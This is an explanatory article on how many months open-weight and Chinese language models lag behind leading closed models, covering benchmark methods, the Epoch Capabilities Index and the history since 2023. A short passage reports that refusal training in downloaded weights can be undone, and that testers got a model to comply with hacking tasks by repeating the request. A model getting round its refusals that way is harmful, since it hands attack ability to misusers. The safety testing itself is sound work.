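# How far open-weight and Chinese AI models trail the leading closed models

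## What is the lag, and between which models is it measured?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A handful of companies build the most capable ones, and most of those companies sell access to their models without letting anyone download them. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download. The published models usually score lower on tests of ability, but newer ones match the leaders' earlier scores some months later. The lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a following model reaching the same level. It roughly indicates how long only a few companies have a new ability, whether useful or dangerous.

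### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights (or parameters, which means nearly the same thing), which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, computers feed enormous quantities of text through the model, compare each prediction of what comes next with what actually does, and adjust the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. The result is a file that can be copied. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has about three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Its file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026), which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes a server full of specialised chips,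 and training it took vastly more, but copying it only requires downloading the file.

A closed model is one whose developer does not release its weights. Other people can use it only through the developer's service, if at all. They type into a website, or their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), and the developer's machines run the model and return the answer. Claude, from the US company Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT models are closed models.

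An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Companies and newspapers often call such models "open source", which overstates their openness. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for models released with their training data and code, so that others can repeat or study the training. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the US institute Ai2, meet this standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because Nvidia publishes much of the training data but not all of it. Full openness is rare among prominent models. Of sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none came with the data recipe asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which publishes the standard definition of open source. Mozilla does describe one fully open national model, which a Swiss public consortium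 trained on public supercomputers. For measuring the lag, open weights are enough, because anyone who has the weights has the model's abilities, with or without the training data.

### Why nobody can undo a release

The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it, block suspicious requests with automatic filters, ban accounts, fix safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on requests passing through the developer's machines.

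The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. People can copy the weights, share them and run them on private systems that nobody monitors. A developer that regrets the release can delete its download page and publish a safer version, but the old copies still work. A licence can restrict what people may lawfully do with the weights, but the copies remain in circulation.

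One safeguard that remains when people download a model is its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is part of the weights. According to AISI, people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. Sometimes they can get around refusals without reversing the training. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks, but it complied after testers repeated the request a few times.

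The same permanence is a large part of the appeal of open-weight models. A hospital or bank can run one on its own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear when the provider revises its products. AISI itself uses open weights for some of its safety research.

A model counts as open-weight only from the day its weights are published, even if its developer promised them earlier. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026 but did not release the weights until 4 November. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, published a ranking on 27 October. The best open-weight model in it scored 46 points if Kimi counted as open-weight, and 32 if only models with downloadable weights counted.

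### What replication means

For the lag, replication means that a follower reaches a similar capability by training its own model rather than by copying the leader's weights.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, put V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o within a point and a half of each other on a composite of four tests, in which 100 marks the best result of that period. GPT-4o's weights, the numbers inside the model, had stayed with OpenAI. DeepSeek had trained a different model that did about as well on the same questions. This would still be replication if DeepSeek had trained partly on text generated by GPT-4o, which developers call distillation, because DeepSeek would not have obtained GPT-4o's weights.

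Someone who stole a leading developer's weights would have its exact model at once, without training anything. The lag therefore does not measure the risk of theft, and a long lag does not protect against it.

### Benchmarks and the frontier

To say that one model has caught up with another, researchers need a common test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. RedMonk (2026), an industry analyst firm, calls a benchmark saturated when all or most models have effectively solved it, so that it no longer separates them. GSM8K, an early benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems, is now saturated.

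Newer benchmarks use tasks that are more like actual jobs. FrontierCode 2.0, from the software company Cognition, has 132 programming tasks in real open-source projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's change. An attempt that fails any essential check scores zero. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. Amazon gives the same reason for trusting its own private tasks, which it draws from its businesses.

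Because any single test is narrow, firms such as Artificial Analysis combine several into one index. The October 2026 version of its Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Two models with similar totals can still score quite differently on individual benchmarks, so whether one has caught up with the other depends on which tests are used. In the October ranking, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model, open or closed, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models work by typing commands into a computer. On a related test made up of scientific research tasks, it scored 34%, against 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

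The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly released model has reached by a given date. Companies have models internally before they release them, and Raschka (2026) points out in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. A lag measured from public releases may therefore understate how far a follower trails the best model inside a leading company.

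### Two comparisons that people merge

"The gap" can refer to two different comparisons, though people often treat open models and Chinese models as one group. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country of origin, bears on when an ability will be available to anyone with enough hardware, with no way to withdraw it. The comparison between Chinese and US models, whether or not their weights are published, bears on competition between the two countries and on what either would give up by slowing down.

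Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, tracks the Chinese and open-weight lags separately. By its index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. It reports that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The averages cover different periods, so the difference between them is not very informative on its own.

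The two comparisons nearly coincide now because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading US models are closed. They differed more in 2023, when all four entries in Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models came from the US company Meta or the French company Mistral. Chinese developers made all but one of the 2025 entries and every entry from February to August 2026. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that by October 2026, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked ahead of the best Western one if Meta and the US start-up Reflection had not just released new models.

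Chinese models and open-weight models overlap only partly. On 16 November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Epoch AI also lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through an API. These models count as Chinese when comparing countries and as closed when comparing open and closed models. If Qwen4-Max or a successor became the best Chinese model, China's lag behind the United States would shrink, but open models' lag behind closed ones would not change.

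On the US side, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its first open-weight models in more than five years, according to GeekWire. Amazon (2026) released the weights of a much stronger model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Two days later, Raschka found that Ergo led the US open-weight models and Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models overall. Mistral's models count in the open–closed comparison but not in the one between China and the United States.

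The main developers and their models at the start of December 2026 are these:

| Developer | Country | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6 series, including GPT-6 Astra | Closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 series, including Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed |
| Meta | United States | Muse Wonder | Closed |
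| Alibaba | China | Qwen4-Max | Closed |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | Open |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | Open |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | Open |
| Reflection | United States | Beam | Open |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | Open |

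Neither comparison measures the gaps between the closed US developers, which are small. In the October ranking from Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point. In the first week of November, Souissi ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the related index that Raschka used. For any one of these companies, the nearest follower is probably another of them.

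### Staged scaling and unilateral pauses

Two proposals for developing AI more safely depend on the lag. Both concern scaling, which means training ever more capable models, mainly with more computing power and data.

In staged scaling, a developer trains models of gradually increasing capability, tests each one for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and continues to the next only if the results are acceptable.

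A unilateral pause is one in which a single developer or country stops scaling further while others continue. It differs from an agreed pause, in which the leading developers all stop together.

In both cases the developer gains time to test, or to let others prepare, but the lag limits how much of that time is useful, because followers keep training in the meantime. AISI similarly describes the lag in cyber abilities as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the first follower to catch up publishes its weights, that window ends permanently.

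## How are benchmark scores turned into a number of months?

Researchers combine each model's benchmark results into a single capability score, then find when the frontier was at the trailing model's score and count the months since. Both steps involve choices, and small ones can change the answer a lot. For Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, reasonable ways of counting give lags from five months to more than seven.

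### Combining many benchmarks into one score

Averaging percentages is a poor way to combine benchmarks. Models often take different tests, so an average favours whichever model took the easier ones. Percentages also bunch together near the top of an easy test. In May 2026 results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the standards agency NIST that tests AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 97% on OTIS-AIME 2025, which has 30 advanced school mathematics problems. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, which has 285 hard hacking puzzles, the same models scored 71% and 32%.

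Examiners met this problem long before AI researchers did. Item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method, developed for testing people, that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version, with one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that the model solves the task, θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as θ rises above δ and 0% as θ falls below it.

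The formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the ratio depends only on the difference between their capabilities. If one model has three times the odds of another on an easy task, it also has three times the odds on a hard one.

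In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI rescales θ for convenience so that a rise of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. A rise of 200 points therefore multiplies the odds by the square root of ten, or about three. Chess ratings use the same convention.

In the May results, GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and V4-Pro had 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 93% chance on a task that V4-Pro solves 50% of the time, a 61% chance on a task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, and a chance above 99% on a task that V4-Pro solves 90% of the time. The last improvement looks small in percentage terms although the advantage in odds is the same, so an easy test can make two quite different models look alike.

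CAISI estimates θ and δ from a grid that records whether each model solved each task. Software searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the grid. If every model has attempted every task, the ranking depends only on the weighted number of tasks each one solved. The difficulty estimates matter when some results are missing, because other models' results show how hard the attempted tasks were. CAISI used this method for V4-Pro, which it ran on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond puzzles. The 32% is an estimate of V4-Pro's score on the full set, calculated from the fitted values.

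CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Without these weights, 285 hacking puzzles would count for far more than 30 mathematics problems. The weights are still a judgement. V4-Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks but trailed it by 33 points on the abstract reasoning benchmark, so a tester who gave mathematics less weight would put V4-Pro further behind.

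### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses the same idea. Its statistical model comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one numerical scale. Epoch estimates a difficulty for each benchmark as a whole, while CAISI estimates one for each task. The index drew on nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

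A model gets a high ECI by scoring well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models score poorly on it. Each definition depends on the other, so the software has to estimate both at once. This lets Epoch AI compare two models that have never taken the same test. For example, if a 2023 model and a 2024 model took one benchmark, and the 2024 model and a 2026 model took a harder one, the 2024 model links the other two, even if the 2026 model would get everything right on the older test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also describes Bayesian modelling, which gives a range of plausible values for each score as well as a single best estimate.

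The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius, so a score means nothing alone and a model at 150 can't be called a certain percentage better than one at 130. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time.

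Scores change after publication because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Kimi K2.6 had an ECI of 151.60 in May 2026 and 151.00 in the data Epoch used on 1 September. Over the same period, the score of GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, rose from 157.73 to 158.55. Some models have no score at first because too few people have published benchmark results for them. V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and had no ECI on Epoch's May page, but by September it had an ECI of 149.24.

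Using a single number also assumes that capability is a single thing. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* disputes this, mainly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models, so no single difficulty ranking fits both. It extends the model to give each test-taker four abilities instead of one. This objection is strongest when the comparison includes humans. Language models are more alike, but their abilities are also uneven, as Kimi K3.1 Pro's are, so the lag for a particular ability may be longer or shorter than the ECI lag.

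### Score gap, backward-looking lag and forward-looking lag

Once every model has a score, the scores can be plotted on a chart with dates along the bottom. The upper line follows the best closed model to date, and the lower line follows the best open-weight model to date. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a post, draws this chart from ECI scores and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines. There are two horizontal distances between them, as well as a vertical one.

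L(t) is the frontier's score at time t, and F(t) is the follower's. The score gap is L(t) − F(t), the difference in points on the same date. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier had the follower's present score, the b for which L(t − b) = F(t). The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's present score, the w for which F(t + w) = L(t).

If both lines rise at the same steady rate, both lags equal the score gap divided by that rate. The lags differ when one line rises faster than the other. If a follower is seven points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year, the backward-looking lag is six months. But if the follower gains only ten points a year, it will need more than eight months to reach the leader's present score.

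A developer wondering how long a new ability will stay with a few companies needs the forward-looking lag, but on release day the developer can know only the backward-looking lag. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and on Epoch AI's May 2026 scores no open-weight model passed it until Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its forward-looking lag was therefore 256 days, or 8.4 months. For GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March 2026, the lag between the United States and China was still unknown in Epoch's September data, because the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.33 against GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.55. The newest models in the data date from 13 August, so that lag was at least 161 days.

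### Epoch's day-by-day calculation

For its estimate of the open-weight lag, Epoch AI goes through the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026 one day at a time. For each day it does the following:

1. It finds the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those available by that day.
2. It looks back through the history of the frontier for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
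3. It counts the days from that date to the day in question.

The average of these daily figures is the reported lag.

The second step depends on what "significantly better" means. An ECI score is uncertain because a somewhat different collection of benchmark results would have produced a somewhat different score. Epoch estimates this uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws results at random from its collection, putting each one back before drawing the next, so the new collection contains some results more than once and lacks others. It then refits the index on the new collection and repeats this many times to get a large set of slightly different versions of the index.

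Epoch compares the open-weight model with a past frontier model in each randomly drawn version of the scores. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of versions, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. Both scores always come from the same version, so if a random draw raises every recent model's score, the effect on the comparison largely cancels out.

This rule favors the follower, which can be behind in 95% of the versions and still count as level. Epoch also tried a stricter rule, which requires the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's. Under that rule, the average lag grows from four months to six. The 5% rule is useful for estimating how short the lag could plausibly be, but the stricter rule gives a better single estimate because it treats errors in both directions alike.

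To compare Chinese and US models, Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other. It then counted the time since the leading US model was last equal to or worse than the best Chinese one. This is simpler than bootstrapping, but the one-point margin is arbitrary.

### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60 on Epoch's May page. To date that score, one needs the whole frontier series, meaning every model that beat all earlier ones when it came out. From GPT-5 up to the release of Kimi K2.6, the table on that page gives this series:

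| Frontier model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.63 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |

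Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Its lag is counted from the release of GPT-5 Pro, the last frontier model it matched, which gives 195 days, or 6.4 months. Counting from GPT-5, which is better known but scored 0.21 points lower than GPT-5 Pro, would give 8.4 months. That two-month difference comes from a score gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either model's score.

The other natural starting point is the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first frontier model to exceed Kimi K2.6. It came out 153 days earlier, which gives a gap of 5.0 months. Epoch's definition uses the most recent date on which the leader was not better. It therefore supports this shorter figure, because GPT-5 Pro was still the leader on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro appeared. The two counts differ because the frontier score jumped from 150.21 to 153.45 in one day, passing Kimi K2.6's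 151.60. Capability inside the companies presumably rose more smoothly, and some unreleased model probably passed 151.60 between October and November. If so, 5.0 and 6.4 months are the lower and upper ends of a range.

Epoch's 5% rule would probably give an even shorter lag. Gemini 3 Pro led Kimi K2.6 by only 1.85 points, and the range of plausible values for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.44 to 159.28. If Kimi K2.6 beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the bootstrap versions, the lag is counted from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro and is 4.3 months. If it also beats GPT-5.2 Pro that often, the lag falls to 2.4 months. The published ranges can't show which lag is correct, because they cover each model separately and the rule is based on a paired comparison. The choice of rule matters because each additional frontier model that counts as matched shortens the lag by the time that model led.

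### Why the lag grows by a day each day

The backward-looking lag runs from the date the frontier passed the follower's best score to the present. It therefore grows by one day each day until a follower releases a model that scores high enough to move that date.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, with an ECI of 148.22. GPT-5, the first frontier model to score higher, had come out 173 days earlier, so the lag on point estimates was 5.7 months. No open-weight model passed GPT-5 for the next twelve weeks, and by 19 April the lag had grown to 255 days, or 8.4 months. Kimi K2.6 came out the next day and reduced the lag to 153 days. By 28 May, the end of Epoch's period, it had grown back to 191 days, or 6.3 months.

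Plotted over time, the lag forms a sawtooth, with low points on the days when followers release models. A figure from one of those days understates the usual lag, which is why the lag is averaged over every day of a period. Averaging these point estimates from 1 January to 28 May gives about seven months. Epoch AI reports six for its strict rule, so its calculation evidently differs in some detail.

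When a model narrowly misses a closed model's score, the measured lag may not fall. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 appeared on 7 April 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, 0.06 points below GPT-5. On point estimates it had not caught up with GPT-5, so the lag was counted from GPT-5's release and stood at 243 days, or 8.0 months. Under the one-point margin, GLM-5.1 equals both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so the count starts at Gemini 3 Pro and the lag is 140 days, or 4.6 months. The September refit raised GLM-5.1's score to 150.85, above both OpenAI models, although the model itself had not changed. Point estimates then give 4.6 months too.

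### Dividing the score gap by the trend

Another method divides the score gap by the speed at which frontier scores are rising, so it doesn't require finding matching models. Epoch AI puts that speed at 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It got this figure by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that were the best available when they came out. Across the ten other frontier models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, scores rose by only six points a year.

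When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.13 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, that gap equals 5.3 months, close to the 5.0 months found by counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release. At the older speed of six points a year, it would equal just over a year. The same gap in points therefore means a shorter lag in months when the frontier is moving faster.

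The two methods react differently to a new closed model. On 23 April 2026, three days after Kimi K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The score gap widened to 7.75 points, or 6.6 months at the trend speed. The backward-looking lag, counted from Gemini 3 Pro, went from 153 days to 156 because three days had passed. A jump at the frontier, however large, doesn't affect this lag immediately, but it can lengthen the lag later if followers take longer to match the new model.

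Refitting also affects the two methods differently. On the September scores, the gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro is 7.55 points, which raises the trend-based estimate from 5.3 months to 6.5. The count since Gemini 3 Pro does not change, because Kimi K2.6 still scores between GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Counting dates is stable unless the follower's score is close to a step in the staircase, as GLM-5.1's is. Dividing by the trend has no such steps, but any change in either model's score directly changes the estimate.

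The lag can also be measured against the trend line instead of actual releases. Epoch's line reaches 151.00, the September score of Kimi K2.6, at the end of August 2025, which gives a lag of 7.6 months. This is longer than the lag measured against actual releases because the real frontier was a little below the line in the weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro came out.

| Way of counting | Lag of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 |
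|---|---|
| Since Gemini 3 Pro, the first frontier model to exceed it | 5.0 months |
| Score gap to GPT-5.4 Pro, at 14 points a year | 5.3 months |
| Since GPT-5 Pro, the last frontier model it matched | 6.4 months |
| Distance from Epoch's trend line (September scores) | 7.6 months |

Epoch's averages for early 2026 were a lag of four months and a gap of eight points. Dividing eight points by 14 points a year gives nearly seven months, about what the point estimates give when averaged day by day. Most of the difference between four months and seven seems to come from the 5% rule, and little from any real narrowing of the gap.

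CAISI also fits one trend line for the United States and one for China, using each country's frontier models since OpenAI's o1. It defines a frontier model as one that is more capable than any earlier model from the same country. For an individual model, though, CAISI finds a US model of similar capability and gives its release date. It matched V4-Pro to GPT-5 and arrived at a lag of about eight months, counted from the release of GPT-5, the last US model V4-Pro had matched, to the release of V4-Pro.

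### Measuring without a combined score

Some researchers don't combine benchmarks into a single score. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and sets score thresholds on each, such as 60% on a particular coding test. For each of about 110 pairs of benchmark and threshold, it measures how long after a closed model an open one reached that score. This method doesn't assume that capability is one-dimensional. It also makes it easy to look at private and public benchmarks separately, which matters because open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones.

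If no open model has reached a threshold yet, as can happen with the hardest ones, only the minimum lag is known. Leaving these thresholds out would bias the average lag towards abilities that proved easy to copy.

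## How did the lag change from 2023 to the end of 2025?

Open-weight and Chinese developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By most measures, they took four to nine months to match OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in September 2024. In the second half of 2025, the closed models widened their lead again. Past catch-ups are the best guide to how long the next one will take, although none of the models involved is near the frontier now.

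### The wait for GPT-4's level

The most prominent open-weight model of 2023 was Llama 2-70B, which Meta released on 18 July. It fell well short of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, let alone GPT-4. SemiAnalysis later ran Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on four tests typical of the time, including school arithmetic and short programming problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7 and Llama 2 scored 39.9, where 100 is the best result of the period. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-choice, graduate-level science questions, Epoch AI measured Llama 2 at 25%, the score expected from guessing.

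People who followed open models were more hopeful than those scores suggest. In November 2023, *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023) reported the common view that open models trailed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but were catching up fast, and found that the best of them already beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on some standard benchmarks. In the dialogue games of *clembench-2024* (2024), the best closed model's lead over the best open one fell from 55 points in June 2023 to 41 in November and 25 in May 2024. The best closed score hardly changed over that period, while open models improved, partly by getting better at following the games' formatting rules.

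GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, while the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis attributes the plateau to OpenAI's focus on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Followers still needed more than a year to catch up, even though the leading model barely improved in that time.

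The date on which they reached it depends on the test:

- **April 2024.** Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 38% on GPQA Diamond against GPT-4's 33%. The margin of error on each score is large enough that this could be a tie.
- **May 2024.** DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of GPT-4 on the ECI, 125 to 126, and Epoch AI counts that as catching up, after about 14 months. Epoch's comparison of the two countries also gives May 2024 as the first time a Chinese model passed GPT-4.
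- **July 2024.** Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4 by the reckoning of a report that Epoch published later that year, after about 16 months.

Epoch estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B with nearly twice the compute used for GPT-4, while DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

### Epoch's 2024 report on open models

Epoch's report was the first widely cited estimate of the lag. According to a November 2024 Time article, the researchers gathered hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used to train them, which had historically been a good proxy for ability. Ben Cottier, who led the work, estimated that the best open models were about one year behind.

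The lag on individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. Open models trailed by six months on GPQA Diamond but by 20 months on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. In August 2025, Epoch AI gave the range as 5 to 22 months, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still cited that range in a policy discussion the following February. One plausible reason is that GPT-4's advantage was mostly in broad knowledge. It barely beat guessing on GPQA Diamond, so open models had little to catch up on there. GPT-4 Turbo raised the score to 43% in November 2023, and an open DeepSeek model matched it seven months later.

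The 16-month figure measures how long it took an open model to match GPT-4, and it gives little indication of how open models compared with the best closed models by then. Llama 3.1-405B scored 128 on the ECI, when the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was five weeks old and scored 130. Epoch treats that difference as noise. An open-weight model was therefore statistically level with the frontier for seven weeks in the summer of 2024, because the frontier had moved so little since GPT-4.

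### Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI ended that parity on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview and o1-mini, its first reasoning models. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, o1-mini is almost seven points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was released twelve weeks earlier. The full o1, released in December, beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on the hardest tier of MATH, a set of competition problems.

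On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model. It came within two percentage points of OpenAI's newest model, o3-mini, on those same competition problems. Using score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap over the whole period was smallest around this release. R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, the first model to cross them.

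This was much faster than the wait for GPT-4, in large part because a reasoning model starts from an ordinary one. The developer adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. DeepSeek could start from V3, which it had released less than a month earlier and which was about level with GPT-4o. Epoch estimates the training compute at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1 in total, so going from V3 to R1 took less than a fifth as much compute as training V3. The idea was also already widely known. SemiAnalysis notes that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before answering, and o1 then showed that it worked.

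Measuring from public release dates makes R1's lag look a little shorter than it was. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, but this measure excludes o3 until its release on 16 April 2025.

R1 did not match o1 on every test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that R1 and its May 2025 update, R1-0528, both fell short of the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve by writing code. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open model had caught up on WeirdML. On SemiAnalysis's own set of tests, R1 started 12.1 points behind o1, and R1-0528 closed that gap after 8.5 months. The time taken to catch up with o1 was therefore four months, 8.5 months or more than eleven months, depending on the measure.

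### The rest of 2025

In November 2024, *Time* wrote that Llama 4 could shrink the gap further if Meta released it openly. Meta did so in April 2025, but the larger version, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7 on the ECI, well below the 139.3 that R1 had reached in January. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August, and it scored 139.6, about the same as R1 more than six months earlier. From R1 onwards, the best open-weight model was always Chinese.

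The table shows the score gap at five points in the year. It uses the December 2025 ECI scores that Epoch AI published with its comparison of the United States and China.

| Date | Leading closed model | ECI | Best open-weight model | ECI | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 146.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 139.3 | 7.4 |
| 28 May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 146.8 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 141.8 | 5.0 |
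| 25 July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.4 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 145.3 | 2.2 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 150.0 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 145.3 | 4.7 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 154.0 | Qwen3 Thinking (Alibaba) | 145.3 | 8.7 |

In late July, open and closed models were nearly tied. Open models then stopped improving on Epoch's index for the rest of the year. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (145.1, November) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (144.6, December) scored about the same as Qwen3 Thinking, while Google and OpenAI continued to improve. Other rankings placed the newer open models higher. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K2 Thinking above every model not made by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, whereas on Epoch's index it came 14th overall and second among open models, as Understanding AI reported.

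Researchers still disagree about whether the lag grew or shrank after R1. *How far behind are open models* finds that it grew from January 2025 on both public and private benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds nearly the reverse on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and was smaller afterwards. That index uses tests hard enough for 2026 models, so models from 2023 and 2024 bunch together near the bottom and their order is noisy. The 17-benchmark analysis is also weak for those years because some of its early scores come from the developers themselves, so neither source is a firm guide to the period before R1.

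### Three months or seven

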